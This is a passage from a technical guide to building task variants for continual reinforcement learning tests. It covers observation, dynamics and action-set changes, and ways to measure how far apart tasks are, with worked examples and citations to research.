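Unless the hypothesis is about reward scale, it is best to keep the highest possible return similar in all variants. *Meta-World+* (2025) trained agents on many robot-arm tasks at once. The agents succeeded more often with a version of the reward functions whose scales were similar across tasks, and the choice of version also affected how the methods compared. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) instead has the agent divide each task's rewards by a factor based on the highest return seen in that task.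 Because each task needs its own factor, this method does not suit a curriculum that withholds the task identity.

### Observation changes and lost information

When a designer changes the observation model, the best behaviour in each state of the world stays the same, but the agent may no longer be able to tell which state it is in. In variant B, painting every blue object yellow keeps all the information the agent needs, but switching to a depth camera loses some of it. If the red and blue objects have the same shape, they look identical in a depth image, so the agent cannot learn to choose between them by sight.

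A segmentation map can hide the difference too. The object in the printed L2Explorer file is blue and belongs to a class called "geometric". If red and blue objects share that class, they get the same mark on the map. To test adaptation to a new sensor, a designer should therefore give the two objects different classes, or different shapes if the new sensor measures depth.

Lighting changes fall in between. Colours stay distinct in slightly dimmer light but disappear in near darkness. At intermediate levels, the agent can identify some objects, perhaps only nearby ones, and the best achievable score falls gradually as the light dims.

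### A controlled change of observation

If the agent sees a list of numbers instead of an image, its observations can be changed without losing any information. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) used such a change in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* to study what happens to old skills just after a task switch. Each task multiplies the same state s by its own matrix T, so the agent sees Ts. The dynamics, rewards and actions stay the same.

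The matrices are orthogonal, which means that TᵀT = I, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. A rotation by 90 degrees in two dimensions has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It turns the state (3, 4) into

(0×3 − 1×4, 1×3 + 0×4) = (−4, 3).

The matrix T, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), turns the state (3, 4) into (−4, 3), and both have length 5. It turns a second state, (1, 0), into (0, 1), and the distance between the two states is √20 before and after. Multiplying (−4, 3) by Tᵀ gives (3, 4) again, so the transformation loses no information.

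Suppose the agent should push right when the first number of the state is positive. In state (3, 4) it should push right, but after the rotation T it sees (−4, 3), and under its old rule it would push left. The original first number is now in second place, so the new rule is "push right if the second number is positive", which is just as simple. Similarly, if the first layer of a neural network multiplies the state s by weights W, then weights WTᵀ give identical results on the rotated input, because WTᵀTs = Ws. Each task is therefore as hard to represent as the others, though the agent still has to find the new weights.

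The numbers (−4, 3) could also be a true state of the unrotated task, where the right action is to push left. To remove this ambiguity, Pusch and colleagues add a label with one position per task, set to 1 for the current task and 0 for the others. With two tasks, the agent would see (−4, 3, 1, 0) in one and (−4, 3, 0, 1) in the other. Leaving out the label makes the test harder.

The study used two standard balancing problems. In CartPole the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and in InvertedPendulum it does so by choosing the strength of the push. Both have a four-number state, and Pusch and colleagues made three tasks from each, so the agent's input had seven numbers. They drew new random matrices for each run. They trained DQN and a discrete-action version of soft actor-critic (SAC) on CartPole, and DDPG and ordinary SAC on InvertedPendulum.

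Before the switches were studied, a control experiment trained agents on all three tasks together. Each algorithm learned all of them, so one network could hold the three solutions. Agents trained on the tasks one after another forgot the earlier ones. The forgetting therefore came from training in sequence, not from any conflict that kept one network from learning all three tasks.

In the main experiment, each time a new task arrived, the agent trained on that task and every earlier one, drawing equal amounts of experience from each. The researchers tested the agent on all tasks every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task, and every 250 steps after that. They ran each algorithm 50 times.

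All four algorithms still dropped sharply in performance on an earlier task after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully. This temporary drop is called the stability gap. Researchers had already found it in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports that it persists there even when the program keeps training on all the old data.

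The experiment's setup does not seem to have caused the drop. At each switch, the researchers emptied the replay buffers and reset the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, but the drop remained when they kept both. It also remained when they reset the exploration settings at each switch, and when they averaged the runs in a way that leaves out extreme results.

The researchers then took the network's weights at the end of each task, interpolated linearly between them, and tested the resulting networks on the first task. For the two SAC agents, these networks did about as well, on average, as those at the endpoints, although performance had dipped during training. So a path that kept the old skill existed, but training did not follow it. For DQN and DDPG, performance also fell along the straight lines between the weights.

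These results come from small problems whose states are four numbers, and Pusch and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover all the changes an agent may face. The method also transfers poorly to images. Multiplying all the pixels by a random orthogonal matrix would scramble the picture, so the usual image networks, which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, would lose their advantage. The collecting agent would need to receive positions and colours as numbers, which L2Explorer can provide alongside the image.

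### Common faults

Changing a task's appearance can also make it harder. If a designer repaints blue objects brown on a brown floor, the agent's score falls because the objects are hard to see. Lighting had this effect in CRLMaze, a 3D maze in which an agent collects columns for a reward of +100 and avoids lanterns, which give -200. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*, Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues (2019) changed the light, the wall textures or the objects' appearance in separate sequences of three maps, and all of them in a fourth sequence.

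The light sequence was the hardest. Dimmer light also reduced how far the agent could see. Averaged over the current map and those already visited, the four learning methods scored 124 to 217 points in the light sequence, compared with 464 to 793 when the objects changed. Much of this gap was there from the start. Just after training on the first light map, the agents scored 93 to 334 on it, while agents in the object sequence scored 930 to 1,365 on their first map. The low average in the light sequence therefore reflects both a hard first map and later forgetting. To separate these effects, a designer can train a new agent on each variant alone and compare the scores.

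Another mistake is to introduce a new object that changes the reward and the observations together. Variant B does this because its red objects look new and carry a new penalty. A later world in *Forager* does it too. After the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and another with a new colour and a new reward replaces it. This design is suitable for testing whether an agent can keep up with endless change, but it makes it hard to tell whether a drop in performance comes from the new reward or the new observations.

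The remedy is to add a variant between A and B in which red objects appear but give no reward. If the agent's return falls there, the new observations alone are enough to disturb it. If the return falls only when red objects start to give negative reward, the new reward caused the drop. The red objects should not block the agent's way in the extra variant, or they will change the dynamics as well.

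Random sampling can make variants overlap. Suppose that a "bright" variant samples its light level evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and a "dim" one between 0.1 and 0.9 (illustrative numbers). Half of the dim episodes would then have light levels between 0.5 and 0.9, which the agent could already have met in the bright block. A good score in the dim variant would look like transfer to new conditions, when much of it came from practice at the same light levels. Ranges of 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.1 to 0.3 do not overlap. Because the code draws new values at every reset, the tester should also record the values used in each episode. L2Explorer makes this easy because it can report the current state of its world in the same format as the file that built it.

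## Building variants that change the dynamics or the available actions

A change to the dynamics alters T(s′|s,a), the rule for what happens after each action. The field looks the same and the same objects give reward, but a familiar action has a new effect. Suppose a blue object lies four metres ahead of the collecting agent and each move covers one metre. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward on the fourth move is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the starting point. If a sticky floor halves the length of each move, the agent needs eight moves and the reward is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The agent's value estimates are now too high, although walking straight ahead is still best. A slippery floor can change the best action too. If the agent would slide past the blue object into a red one just behind it, it has to slow down or approach from another side.

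Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use it to plan. A change in the dynamics makes those predictions wrong. It also does more damage to stored experience than a reward change. Changing the reward for blue objects leaves the recorded next states accurate, but changing the floor makes them wrong, so an agent that replays them trains on the old dynamics.

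A single image seldom shows the dynamics. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (Sodhani, Meier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving on a wet street, where the driver sees the road but not its friction. An agent has to infer such a parameter from the effects of its actions, which may take little experience. Sodhani and colleagues trained a small network to estimate a changed parameter from the last five observations and actions of a simulated robot that moved at random, and its loss was below 0.0001 in all four environments. If this was the mean squared error, a typical estimate was off by about 0.008. That error is small for torso lengths between 0.6 and 1.5, but larger than the steps of 0.005 between neighbouring foot lengths.

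An agent with memory can therefore detect a slippery floor as soon as it moves, even in an evaluation block that hides rewards, though it could not tell B from B-reversed in such a block.

### Changing physical settings at intervals

The usual method is to change a few settings of a physics simulator on a schedule. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Cherif and colleagues, 2024) does this with two environments from CARL, a suite of tasks with adjustable physics. In LunarLander, where a craft fires its engines to land, agents trained for 10 million steps and the settings changed every 500,000 steps, giving 20 variants. In DMCQuadruped, which has a four-legged robot, agents trained for 12 million steps and the settings changed every 1.5 million, giving eight variants. The reward function stayed the same, and the agents were not told about the changes. Chung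 and colleagues generated 20 sequences for each environment and ran every agent three times on each sequence. All agents faced the same sequences, so none could benefit from getting easier ones.

The paper mentions gravity, wind and joint stiffness as examples of settings to vary, but its printed code does not vary stiffness. For the quadruped, the code draws gravity and motor strength uniformly between 0.3 and 1.3 and cycles the wind through five settings. For LunarLander, it draws vertical gravity between 0.2 and 1.5 and engine power between 1.0 and 1.5, and cycles a sideways pull through values near −2, 0 and 2. It also rejects a LunarLander draw unless the absolute changes in the randomly drawn settings add up to more than 1.0. Chung and colleagues wanted the return to dip after each change, so that the agent had to learn a new policy. One drawn setting controls the random push that the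 craft receives at the start of an episode. This affects the starting states and not the dynamics, so a designer using the code to test changes in dynamics alone should hold it constant.

The study's other two environments mainly change the goal. One is a 15-by-15 grid of nine rooms in which the target moves every 40,000 steps. The other uses Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, in sequences of ten tasks with a million steps each. Chung and colleagues were studying loss of plasticity, so they scored each task by the agent's average performance while it was learning that task, which does not measure forgetting. Their method, which keeps the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular to one another, improved the standard agent more than the alternatives did in all four environments.

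How a designer draws the values matters as much as the range. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) trains simulated ants and humanoids for 400 million steps and draws a new ground friction between 0.02 and 2.0 every 20 million steps. The draw is log-uniform, so half of the values fall between 0.02 and 0.2, and half between 0.2 and 2.0. A uniform draw would put only about 9 percent of values below 0.2, so the agent would seldom train on slippery ground. The ant test has the same name as an earlier one, SlipperyAnt, but it runs on a different simulator, which changes the rewards and dynamics, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

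With a fixed list of values, a sequence can return to exactly the same variant. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) uses five friction levels for each robot and goes through them twice, measuring adaptation on the first pass and recovery on the second.

*MOBODY* (2025) studies learning from recorded data, not continual learning, but a curriculum designer can reuse its task variants. These halve gravity, multiply friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, limit a joint's rotation to imitate a break, or resize a limb, all without changing the size of the observation or the action. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) also builds variants from damaged versions of two standard robots.

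In L2Explorer, the agent's commands set its speed and turning rate directly by default, so it does not slide. The easiest dynamics variants change its top speed, its top turning rate or how objects move. The rules for interacting with objects need more care, because editing them can change both the dynamics and the reward function of the POMDP. In the file that Johnson and colleagues print, one entry sets which event removes an object (part of the dynamics), and the entry beside it sets which event gives the reward (part of the reward function).

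The schedule, rather than the agent's behaviour, should trigger each change. Sodhani and colleagues distinguish passive changes, such as snow on a road, from active ones, which the agent's behaviour causes. If a robot's joints wore out with use, an agent that moved more would wear them out sooner, so two agents in the same curriculum would face different tests.

### Values between and beyond the training values

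A designer may want to know whether an agent has learned how a parameter works or only the particular values it has met. Sodhani and colleagues tested this by leaving a gap in the middle of the training values and reserving others at the ends. In their framework, the block contextual MDP, a hidden context selects the rewards, dynamics and observations. They changed one physical parameter in each of four environments:

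| Environment | Parameter | Training values | Test values between | Test values beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | finger size | 0.05–0.0875, 0.15–0.1875 | 0.1–0.1375 | 0.01–0.0375, 0.2–0.5 |
| Cheetah Run | torso length | 0.6–0.75, 1.0–1.5 | 0.8–0.95 | 0.3–0.55, 1.2–1.5 |
| Walker Walk | ground friction | 0.8–0.95, 1.2–1.35 | 1.0–1.15 | 0.3–0.75, 1.4–1.9 |
| Walker Walk | foot length | 0.09–0.105, 0.13–0.145 | 0.11–0.125 | 0.03–0.085, 0.15–0.21 |

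In the torso row, the values "beyond" the training range mistakenly include 1.25, 1.4 and 1.5, which are also training values, and 1.2, which lies between two training values. Only the four shortest torsos are outside the range. If the experiments used the printed values, half of that test was easier than extrapolation. This mistake is easy to make, but a short script that compares the lists before training would catch it.

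These agents learned from images, so they could see a longer torso or foot. Only the friction test changes the dynamics without changing what the agents see. The agents received no weight updates during testing and adapted only by using their last five interactions. A continual learning curriculum could use the same split of values and add learning blocks to measure how fast an agent learns a friction level it could not handle at first.

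### Physical changes that one policy can absorb

An agent may score well on every dynamics variant because a single cautious policy works for all of them. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls variants "overlapping" if one policy that ignores the context can do well on all of them, and "non-overlapping" if every memoryless policy that ignores the context falls clearly short on at least one.

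In their Actuator Inversion Benchmark, changes in gravity, friction or motor strength count as overlapping. The non-overlapping variants include ones where the same motor command has the opposite effect. As with Kessler and colleagues' pendulum, no compromise policy works for both directions. The reward function stays the same throughout. On contexts the agents had not trained on, Benad and colleagues' method, which infers the context from recent experience, beat a single policy trained on randomly varied physics by 58.1 percent on average. It beat a standard agent that was told the context by 11.5 percent.

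Their test allows no learning after training, but the distinction also applies to curricula. If one way of walking works at two friction levels, an agent may keep its score on the first after learning the second only because it never had to change how it walks. This depends on the range of friction, and a factor of 100 may well require two ways of walking. To check, a designer can train one agent without memory on all the variants mixed together. If it performs as well as agents trained on each variant alone, the variants are a poor test of forgetting.

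### Is it realistic to change the physics?

*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) objects that changing the physical properties of one environment can be unrealistic, because real-world physics does not change. The laws of motion are constant, but roads freeze, loads shift and joints wear out. If an agent cannot observe such changes, they have the same effect as a new transition rule.

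The paper's stronger criticism concerns dynamics that change by accident. Continual World, a benchmark that strings Meta-World tasks together, has one task in which the arm opens a door and another in which it opens a drawer. The two scenes look similar, so the same movement from a similar position can have different results. An agent that learns a single model of the world then receives contradictory data, although the designer meant to change only the goal. The paper's own benchmark, Continual Bench, places its six tasks side by side in one world with one set of dynamics. The collecting example can use the same precaution by including red, blue and green objects in every variant, so that the designer can change which ones give reward without changing what the agent can bump into.

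### The car and the motorcycle

A variant that changes the dynamics can also change what the agent sees. One team in DARPA's lifelong learning programme, described by Baker and colleagues, used three tasks in the CARLA driving simulator: driving a car, riding a motorcycle, and riding the motorcycle in the opposite lane. The vehicles differed in mass, drag, wheel friction, wheel damping, wheel radius and maximum steering angle. The camera direction also differed, from straight ahead on the car to turned by 45 degrees on the motorcycle.

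A switch from car to motorcycle therefore changes both the dynamics and the observation model. If an agent drives the car well and the motorcycle badly, it may have misjudged the braking distance or failed to recognise the road from an angle. This was not a problem for the programme, which was meant to measure lifelong learning as a whole, but it prevents anyone from attributing a score to the dynamics alone.

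As with variant D, the designer can separate the causes by testing each change alone, on a car with the turned camera and a motorcycle with the straight one. Together with the originals, these variants form a 2 by 2 design. Suppose that an agent trains on the ordinary car, and the tester then freezes it and scores it on all four (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Camera straight ahead | Camera turned 45° |
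|---|---|---|
| Car physics | 90 | 60 |
| Motorcycle physics | 75 | 40 |

With only the two original tasks, the tester sees a drop from 90 to 40. The full table divides it up. New physics alone costs 15 points, and the new camera alone costs 30. Together they cost 50, which is 5 more than the sum, so the two changes may make each other worse. This extra loss is the interaction:

(40 − 60) − (75 − 90) = −5

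The interaction is the hardest part to measure because it combines four noisy scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 and the interaction has a standard error of 10, so an interaction of 5 points would be indistinguishable from noise. Testing the same frozen agents in all four cells helps because some of the random variation from training cancels out.

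The design separates the effect of physics from the effect of the camera, but it doesn't separate the effect of mass from that of friction. The designer can swap the body settings and the wheel settings as two groups, and test individual settings only if one group matters, rather than test all 64 combinations of the six physical differences. The designer also needs the score of an agent trained on each cell alone, because a motorcycle may be harder to ride and a turned camera may hide part of the lane.

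### New effects for the same commands

Changing the maximum steering angle is a borderline case between changing the dynamics and changing the actions. "Full left" is still a valid command, but it turns the wheels by a different amount, so formally the action set A stays the same and only the transition function T changes.

The cleanest variant swaps two actions, such as the collecting agent's "turn left" and "turn right". The new dynamics are T′(s′|s,a) = T(s′|s,σ(a)), where σ exchanges left and right and leaves the other actions alone. If rewards depend only on where the agent goes and what it picks up, the best possible return from every state stays the same, because the agent can reproduce any earlier behaviour by exchanging the two actions. In a network with one output per action, exchanging the weights that feed those two outputs restores the old behaviour exactly. The variant is therefore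 just as hard as the original, whereas a slippery floor may lower the best possible return.

A swap like this creates the same kind of conflict as B and B-reversed, but it is easier to detect because the view moves the wrong way after a single turn. An agent with a memory can then correct itself without waiting for a reward.

### Fewer commands, more commands, or another format

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, study changes to the set of actions. Their example is a robot that has learned to grasp with two fingers and then gains two more or loses one. They define four cases: the set grows, it shrinks, new actions replace some of the old ones, or new actions replace all of them. An action that remains available keeps its effect and reward, so only the set of actions changes. Their experiments cover growth, shrinkage and combinations of the two in three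 environments.

The effect of removing a command depends on what can replace it. If the collecting agent turns in steps of 90 degrees and loses "turn left", it can turn right three times instead, which takes two extra steps. If it loses the command for picking things up, and objects give reward only when the agent uses that command, no policy can earn any reward. The tester then can't infer anything about learning from a score of zero. The useful cases are in between, where the agent can still succeed but has to do it differently. The designer can check for these by training a new agent with only the remaining commands.

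When a variant adds a command instead, the old policy still works, so a trained agent that rarely tries anything new may never discover what the command does. Its score will then stay level, just as it would if the command were useless. The designer must therefore ensure that the new command raises the best possible return, for example by adding a "jump" that reaches objects behind a low wall. Language-model agents face a similar problem when they gain new tools.

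A variant can change the format of the agent's actions. In L2Explorer, an action is normally a pair of continuous numbers, one for forward speed and one for turning speed. The designer can add a yes-or-no "interact" signal or convert the two numbers into a short list of fixed choices. Fixed choices reduce precision, since an agent that can only turn in large steps may be unable to face an object exactly. Switching formats partway through the agent's lifetime also rules out both standard DQN, which needs a list of choices, and DDPG, which needs continuous numbers, unless someone adapts them.

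### Fitting the changes into one network

An ordinary network has a fixed number of outputs, so a policy with four outputs cannot choose a fifth action, and a policy that outputs two speeds cannot choose from a list of actions. The simplest solution is to use the same action format in every task. Chung and colleagues note that Meta-World tasks are easy to combine because they all use the same arm and a four-number action. For a similar reason, *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* changes friction but keeps each robot's body the same. A different body would generally change the sizes of the observation and the action, making them incompatible with the method's stored policies.

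If the action set has to change, the designer can give the network one output for every action that appears in any variant and mask those missing from the current one. Masking sets the missing actions' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the collecting agent chooses forward with probability 0.4, left with 0.2, right with 0.1 and pick-up with 0.3. Masking pick-up divides the other probabilities by 0.7, which gives about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

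Masking the removed actions gives a valid policy, but it may be a bad one. Pan and colleagues point out that the best policy for the full action set may not be best for each smaller set. For example, an agent that has learned to jump a ditch walks straight up to it. If the tester then masks the jump, the agent is left at the edge when it should have gone round. This approach also requires the designer to know every future action in advance, which may be reasonable in a planned test but is rarely possible outside one.

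A mask can also act as a task label if only one variant lacks the pick-up command and the agent receives the mask as input. To avoid revealing the variant, the designer can keep the command but make it do nothing, so that the agent has to discover the change by trying it. This test is harder, and a frozen agent without memory may fail it badly because it can keep choosing the useless command as long as its view stays the same.

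Padding applies the same idea to continuous actions. The network always outputs the largest number of values that any variant needs, and the environment ignores the surplus. If the environment doesn't signal which values it ignores, padding reveals nothing about the variant until the agent observes that one of its outputs has no effect. Padding can still disturb learning. For example, soft actor-critic rewards the agent for varied actions, and it counts random variation in an ignored value as much as variation in a real one. Padding the observation reveals more, because a block of constant zeros in the input can show which variant is running.

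Separate output heads avoid the mismatch because each action set gets a last layer of its own size and format. If the test software chooses the head, it reveals the task identity to the agent. If the agent chooses, as OWL does, the test also measures how well the agent recognises the variant. A new head also starts untrained, even for actions the old head already handled, which can hide transfer the agent would otherwise have shown.

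Some methods change the network as the action set changes. An early one, in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019), uses the structure among actions to build a policy whose size does not depend on the number of actions. In Pan and colleagues' action-adaptive method, the agent first explores without rewards and learns to represent each action by the change of state it causes. The policy then chooses an effect, and a second network, the decoder, translates it into an available action. The decoder gains outputs when actions appear and masks them when actions vanish, while elastic weight consolidation limits its forgetting. The method outperformed the others in their tests, but it explores each new action set before it learns the task. It therefore requires a signal that the set has changed and a list of the actions now available, and a fair comparison would give the other methods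 the same information.

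## Measuring how far apart two variants are

Dimming the light and swapping two rewards both change the collecting agent's problem, but a designer needs to know which change is bigger. A measure of the distance between variants helps the designer order them from near to far, split a change into steps of similar size, and plot forgetting against the size of the change.

Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, define a task distance as any function that gives a pair of tasks a number from zero upwards, with smaller numbers for more similar tasks. The distance from one task to another need not equal the distance back. Some distances compare parts of the decision processes, such as rewards or transitions, and a designer can often calculate them before training any agent. Others compare what agents learn, so they require training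 first.

### Distances between settings

The easiest distances to compute come from the files that build each world. For L2Explorer, Johnson and colleagues propose measuring how much the settings differ between two of these files, called reset files. A designer can subtract numerical settings directly but needs to convert words to numbers first. For example, "green" becomes the colour vector (0, 128, 0).

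In the collecting example, with each colour channel scaled from 0 to 1, blue is (0, 0, 1), red is (1, 0, 0) and mid-green is (0, 0.5, 0). The straight-line distances are:

- blue to red: √(1² + 0² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41
- blue to mid-green: √(0² + 0.5² + 1²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12

By this measure, the green objects in variant C are closer to blue than the red objects in variant B are. The ranking depends on the shade of green, because pure green (0, 1, 0) is 1.41 from blue, the same distance as red. It also depends on using the same scale for every colour. The sample L2Explorer file gives colours from 0 to 1, while (0, 128, 0) uses a scale of 0 to 255, and mixing the two gives a distance of about 128 between blue and green.

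The distances 1.41 and 1.12 do not depend on the objects' rewards. The agent loses a point for touching red and gains one for touching green, but swapping these rewards would change neither distance. The colour distance between B and B-reversed is zero, even though they call for opposite behaviour.

Differences in several settings are hard to combine into one number because the settings have different units. In the sample file, the light intensity is 3.0 and the agent's top turning speed is 90. Cutting the light to 0.3 is a difference of 2.7, and cutting the turning speed to 80 is a difference of 10, so plain subtraction makes the slightly slower turning look like the larger change. Dividing each difference by the setting's range, say 0 to 3 for light and 0 to 90 for turning, gives 0.9 and 0.11. These values are more sensible, but they depend partly on the ranges the designer chose.

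To represent the positions of objects, Johnson and colleagues suggest an occupancy map, a grid that marks which cells contain an object. Counting the cells that differ between two maps is crude, because two cells differ whether an object moves one cell or nine. The Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one arrangement into the other, is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second.

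The same choice arises when two variants differ in the probability distribution that places the objects. Narayan and Leong, in *Effects of Task Similarity on Policy Transfer with Selective Exploration*, base a lightweight task measure on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares how much probability two distributions give to each outcome. This distance is at its maximum whenever the distributions don't overlap. If one variant places objects in the western third of the field, variants that use the middle third and the eastern third are equally far from it by Jensen–Shannon distance, but by Wasserstein distance the eastern one is twice as far away as the middle one.

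### Adding the rewards

*Task Similarity Measures for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Task Libraries* (Carroll and Seppi, 2005) proposes four distances, one of which is based on reward structure. The simplest version averages the squared difference between the two reward functions over all states and actions. Another method in the survey by Visús and colleagues represents each reward function as a weighted sum of features and compares the two sets of weights using the cosine distance, which is 0 if the weights point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

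For variant B, the weights are the rewards for blue and red objects, (1, −1). Three changes to B show how the measures disagree:

| Change to variant B | Colour distance | Straight-line reward distance | Cosine reward distance | Does the best policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiply both rewards by 10 | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | no |
| swap the two rewards | 0 | 2.8 | 2 | yes, completely |
| repaint the red objects mid-green, still worth −1 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | no, but the agent must recognise a new colour |

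The straight-line distance is much larger for a harmless rescaling than for a complete reversal. The cosine distance gets these three cases right, but it has other faults. For example, shrinking the penalty for red from −1 to −0.1 gives a cosine distance of about 0.23, although an agent that can walk around red objects should still do so.

The difference between two variants' settings works best as a distance when only one setting changes. *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (2023) estimates the similarity between versions of simulated robot tasks. The similarity of the dynamics changed roughly linearly as the damping in a running robot's joints changed in equal steps, and it declined steadily as a four-legged robot's legs got longer or shorter. Among the reward variants, the least similar one replaced a positive reward with a negative one, a kind of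 change that a colour distance misses.

### How well settings predict transfer

Johnson and colleagues warn that their distances may not predict transfer. Learning one task may not help an algorithm at all with another that looks similar to a person, and tasks that are similar for one algorithm may not be similar for another.

An experiment with Ms. Pac-Man supports this warning, with qualifications. Sinapov, Narvekar and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Inter-Task Transferability in the Absence of Target Task Samples*, built 192 variants by changing the maze, the number of ghosts, how the ghosts behave and how much they slow down when the player can eat them. An agent learned each variant from scratch, then trained the resulting policy for 30 games on each of the other 191. The researchers measured the benefit of transfer as the agent's average lead over an untrained agent in those games.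 Counting all repeats, the agent played more than 170 million games.

The researchers tried to choose the best starting variant for a new one from its description alone, a list of 17 numbers. Picking the variant with the nearest description worked better than picking at random. A statistical model trained on pairs of variants whose transfer had been measured did much better than either, and about 20 variants, or 400 pairs, were enough to train it. The descriptions therefore help predict transfer, but the plain distance between them is a weak predictor.

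Transfer between two variants can depend on which one the agent learns first, but a plain distance is the same in either order. In some variants of Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts keep approaching after she eats a power pill, so the agent can learn to stand still and wait for them. That habit is useless against ordinary ghosts, which flee. Sinapov and colleagues found that models using absolute or squared differences between the variants' descriptions did worse than one that accounted for their order.

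### Overlap between the best policies

A designer can compare the best policies for two variants instead of the variants themselves. Policy overlap, another measure that Carroll and Seppi propose, can be defined as the share of states in which those policies choose the same action.

Suppose a corridor has nine cells, with a blue object in the first and a red one in the last, and the agent starts in one of the seven cells between them. In B, its best first move is always towards the blue object. Three changes to the rewards give these overlaps with B:

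- Red is worth −0.1 instead of −1. The agent still heads for blue from everywhere, so the overlap is 7 out of 7.
- Red is worth +1, like blue. The agent should collect the nearer object first, which means moving towards blue from three cells, towards red from three, and either way from the middle. Counting the middle as agreement, the overlap is 4 out of 7.
- The rewards swap, as in B-reversed. The overlap is 0.

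This measure ignores changes that don't affect behaviour, such as rescaling every reward. Some methods compare the agent's value estimates instead, but rescaling affects those, because multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies every value by ten.

Measuring policy overlap among N variants requires training one agent per variant and making N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which need no further training. Ten variants need 10 training runs and 45 comparisons. In a world as small as the corridor, the designer can calculate the best policies exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a learner. In a larger world, the designer has to use trained policies, which also reflect the learner's mistakes and arbitrary choices. For example, two agents trained on the same variant may walk around opposite sides of a wall. Measuring the overlap between two such agents first is therefore worthwhile, because a gap between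 variants that is no larger than theirs isn't evidence that the variants differ.

Overlap also counts every state equally, even though one wrong step at the edge of a ditch may make the agent fail the episode, while a different but equally short route does no harm. A simple alternative is to freeze the agent trained on each variant, run it on all the other variants, and record how much return it loses. For N variants, this adds N(N − 1) short evaluations. The loss from variant A to variant B may differ from the loss from B to A, as with transfer. But this doesn't measure whether the old skill would speed up learning on the new variant.

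### Training on every pair

The most direct way to measure the distance between two variants is to train an agent on one, continue training it on the other, and compare its progress there with that of an agent that starts the second variant from scratch. Repeating this for every ordered pair of variants gives a transfer matrix.

*Continual World* (Wołczyk et al., 2021) measured a transfer matrix for ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and used it to choose the tasks and their order in the benchmark's main sequence. For each pair, the agent trained for a million steps on the first task and then a million on the second. Each cell averages at least 20 runs with different random seeds. A score of 0 means that the first task made no difference, 1 is the highest possible score, and a negative score means that the first task slowed learning on the second.

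The scores in the 100 cells averaged 0.28, and only a few were negative. The second task mattered much more than the first. Averaged over first tasks, the scores ranged from −0.05 when the second task was pushing an object to 0.59 when it was pushing an object back. Averaged over second tasks, they ranged only from 0.20 to 0.39. Some tasks therefore gained from nearly any earlier training. Sinapov and colleagues found the same pattern in Ms. Pac-Man, where variants with the hardest maze were the most likely to benefit from transfer.

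A raw cell therefore mixes the relation between two tasks with how readily the second one benefits from any practice. Subtracting the second task's average isolates the relation. Learning to push and then to unplug a peg scored 0.81, which is 0.29 above the average for unplugging a peg. The opposite order scored −0.28, which is 0.23 below the average for pushing. A symmetric distance would miss this difference because it gives both orders the same value.

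Task names are also a poor guide to how far apart two variants are. The benchmark includes pushing an object and pushing an object past a wall, and transfer between them was close to zero in both directions (−0.06 and −0.04).

A task should be at distance zero from itself, but the diagonal of a transfer matrix does not always show this. An agent that trained on pushing and then trained on pushing again scored −0.01, no better than an agent starting from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues traced this to what the learner did at a task switch. It emptied its replay buffer and took its first 10,000 actions at random, and training on that random data damaged the skill. When they used a single output head and kept the buffer, the score for pushing rose to 0.64, and the average for all ten repeated tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.58. When they dropped the random actions instead, the average rose to 0.61.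 The tasks were the same throughout, so a transfer matrix depends on the learner as well as the tasks.

Measuring the whole matrix also takes a lot of computing. Ten tasks need 10 first runs, which can double as the from-scratch comparison, and 100 second runs. With 20 seeds and a million steps per run, that comes to 2.2 billion steps. Wołczyk and colleagues report about 100 hours for 20 million steps, so the runs would take about 11,000 hours if done one after another.

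| Measure | Training runs for N variants, per seed | With 10 variants | Dependence on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference between settings | none | 0 | none |
| overlap of best policies | N, or none if the designer can calculate them | 10 | some, through the trained policies |
| transfer matrix | N + N² | 110 | strong |

Carroll and Seppi concluded that the best measure depends on the method of transfer. When a test compares several agents, this is a reason to measure behavioural distances with one reference learner and use the same distances for every agent. If each agent supplied its own distances, their plots would have different horizontal axes and could not be compared. A designer should also avoid plotting transfer against a distance computed from transfer in the same runs, because the two would be related by construction.

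### Does forgetting grow with distance?

In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) tries to plot forgetting against task difference. The agent has to travel through a network of paths from the westernmost junction to the easternmost in as few steps as possible. The paths are the borders in a Voronoi diagram, which divides a plane into regions by assigning each location to the nearest of a set of points. The outer points stay fixed, while 3, 5 or 15 points in the middle determine the shape of a shortcut. Graham made related tasks by moving the middle points partway towards a second random arrangement, in ten increments.

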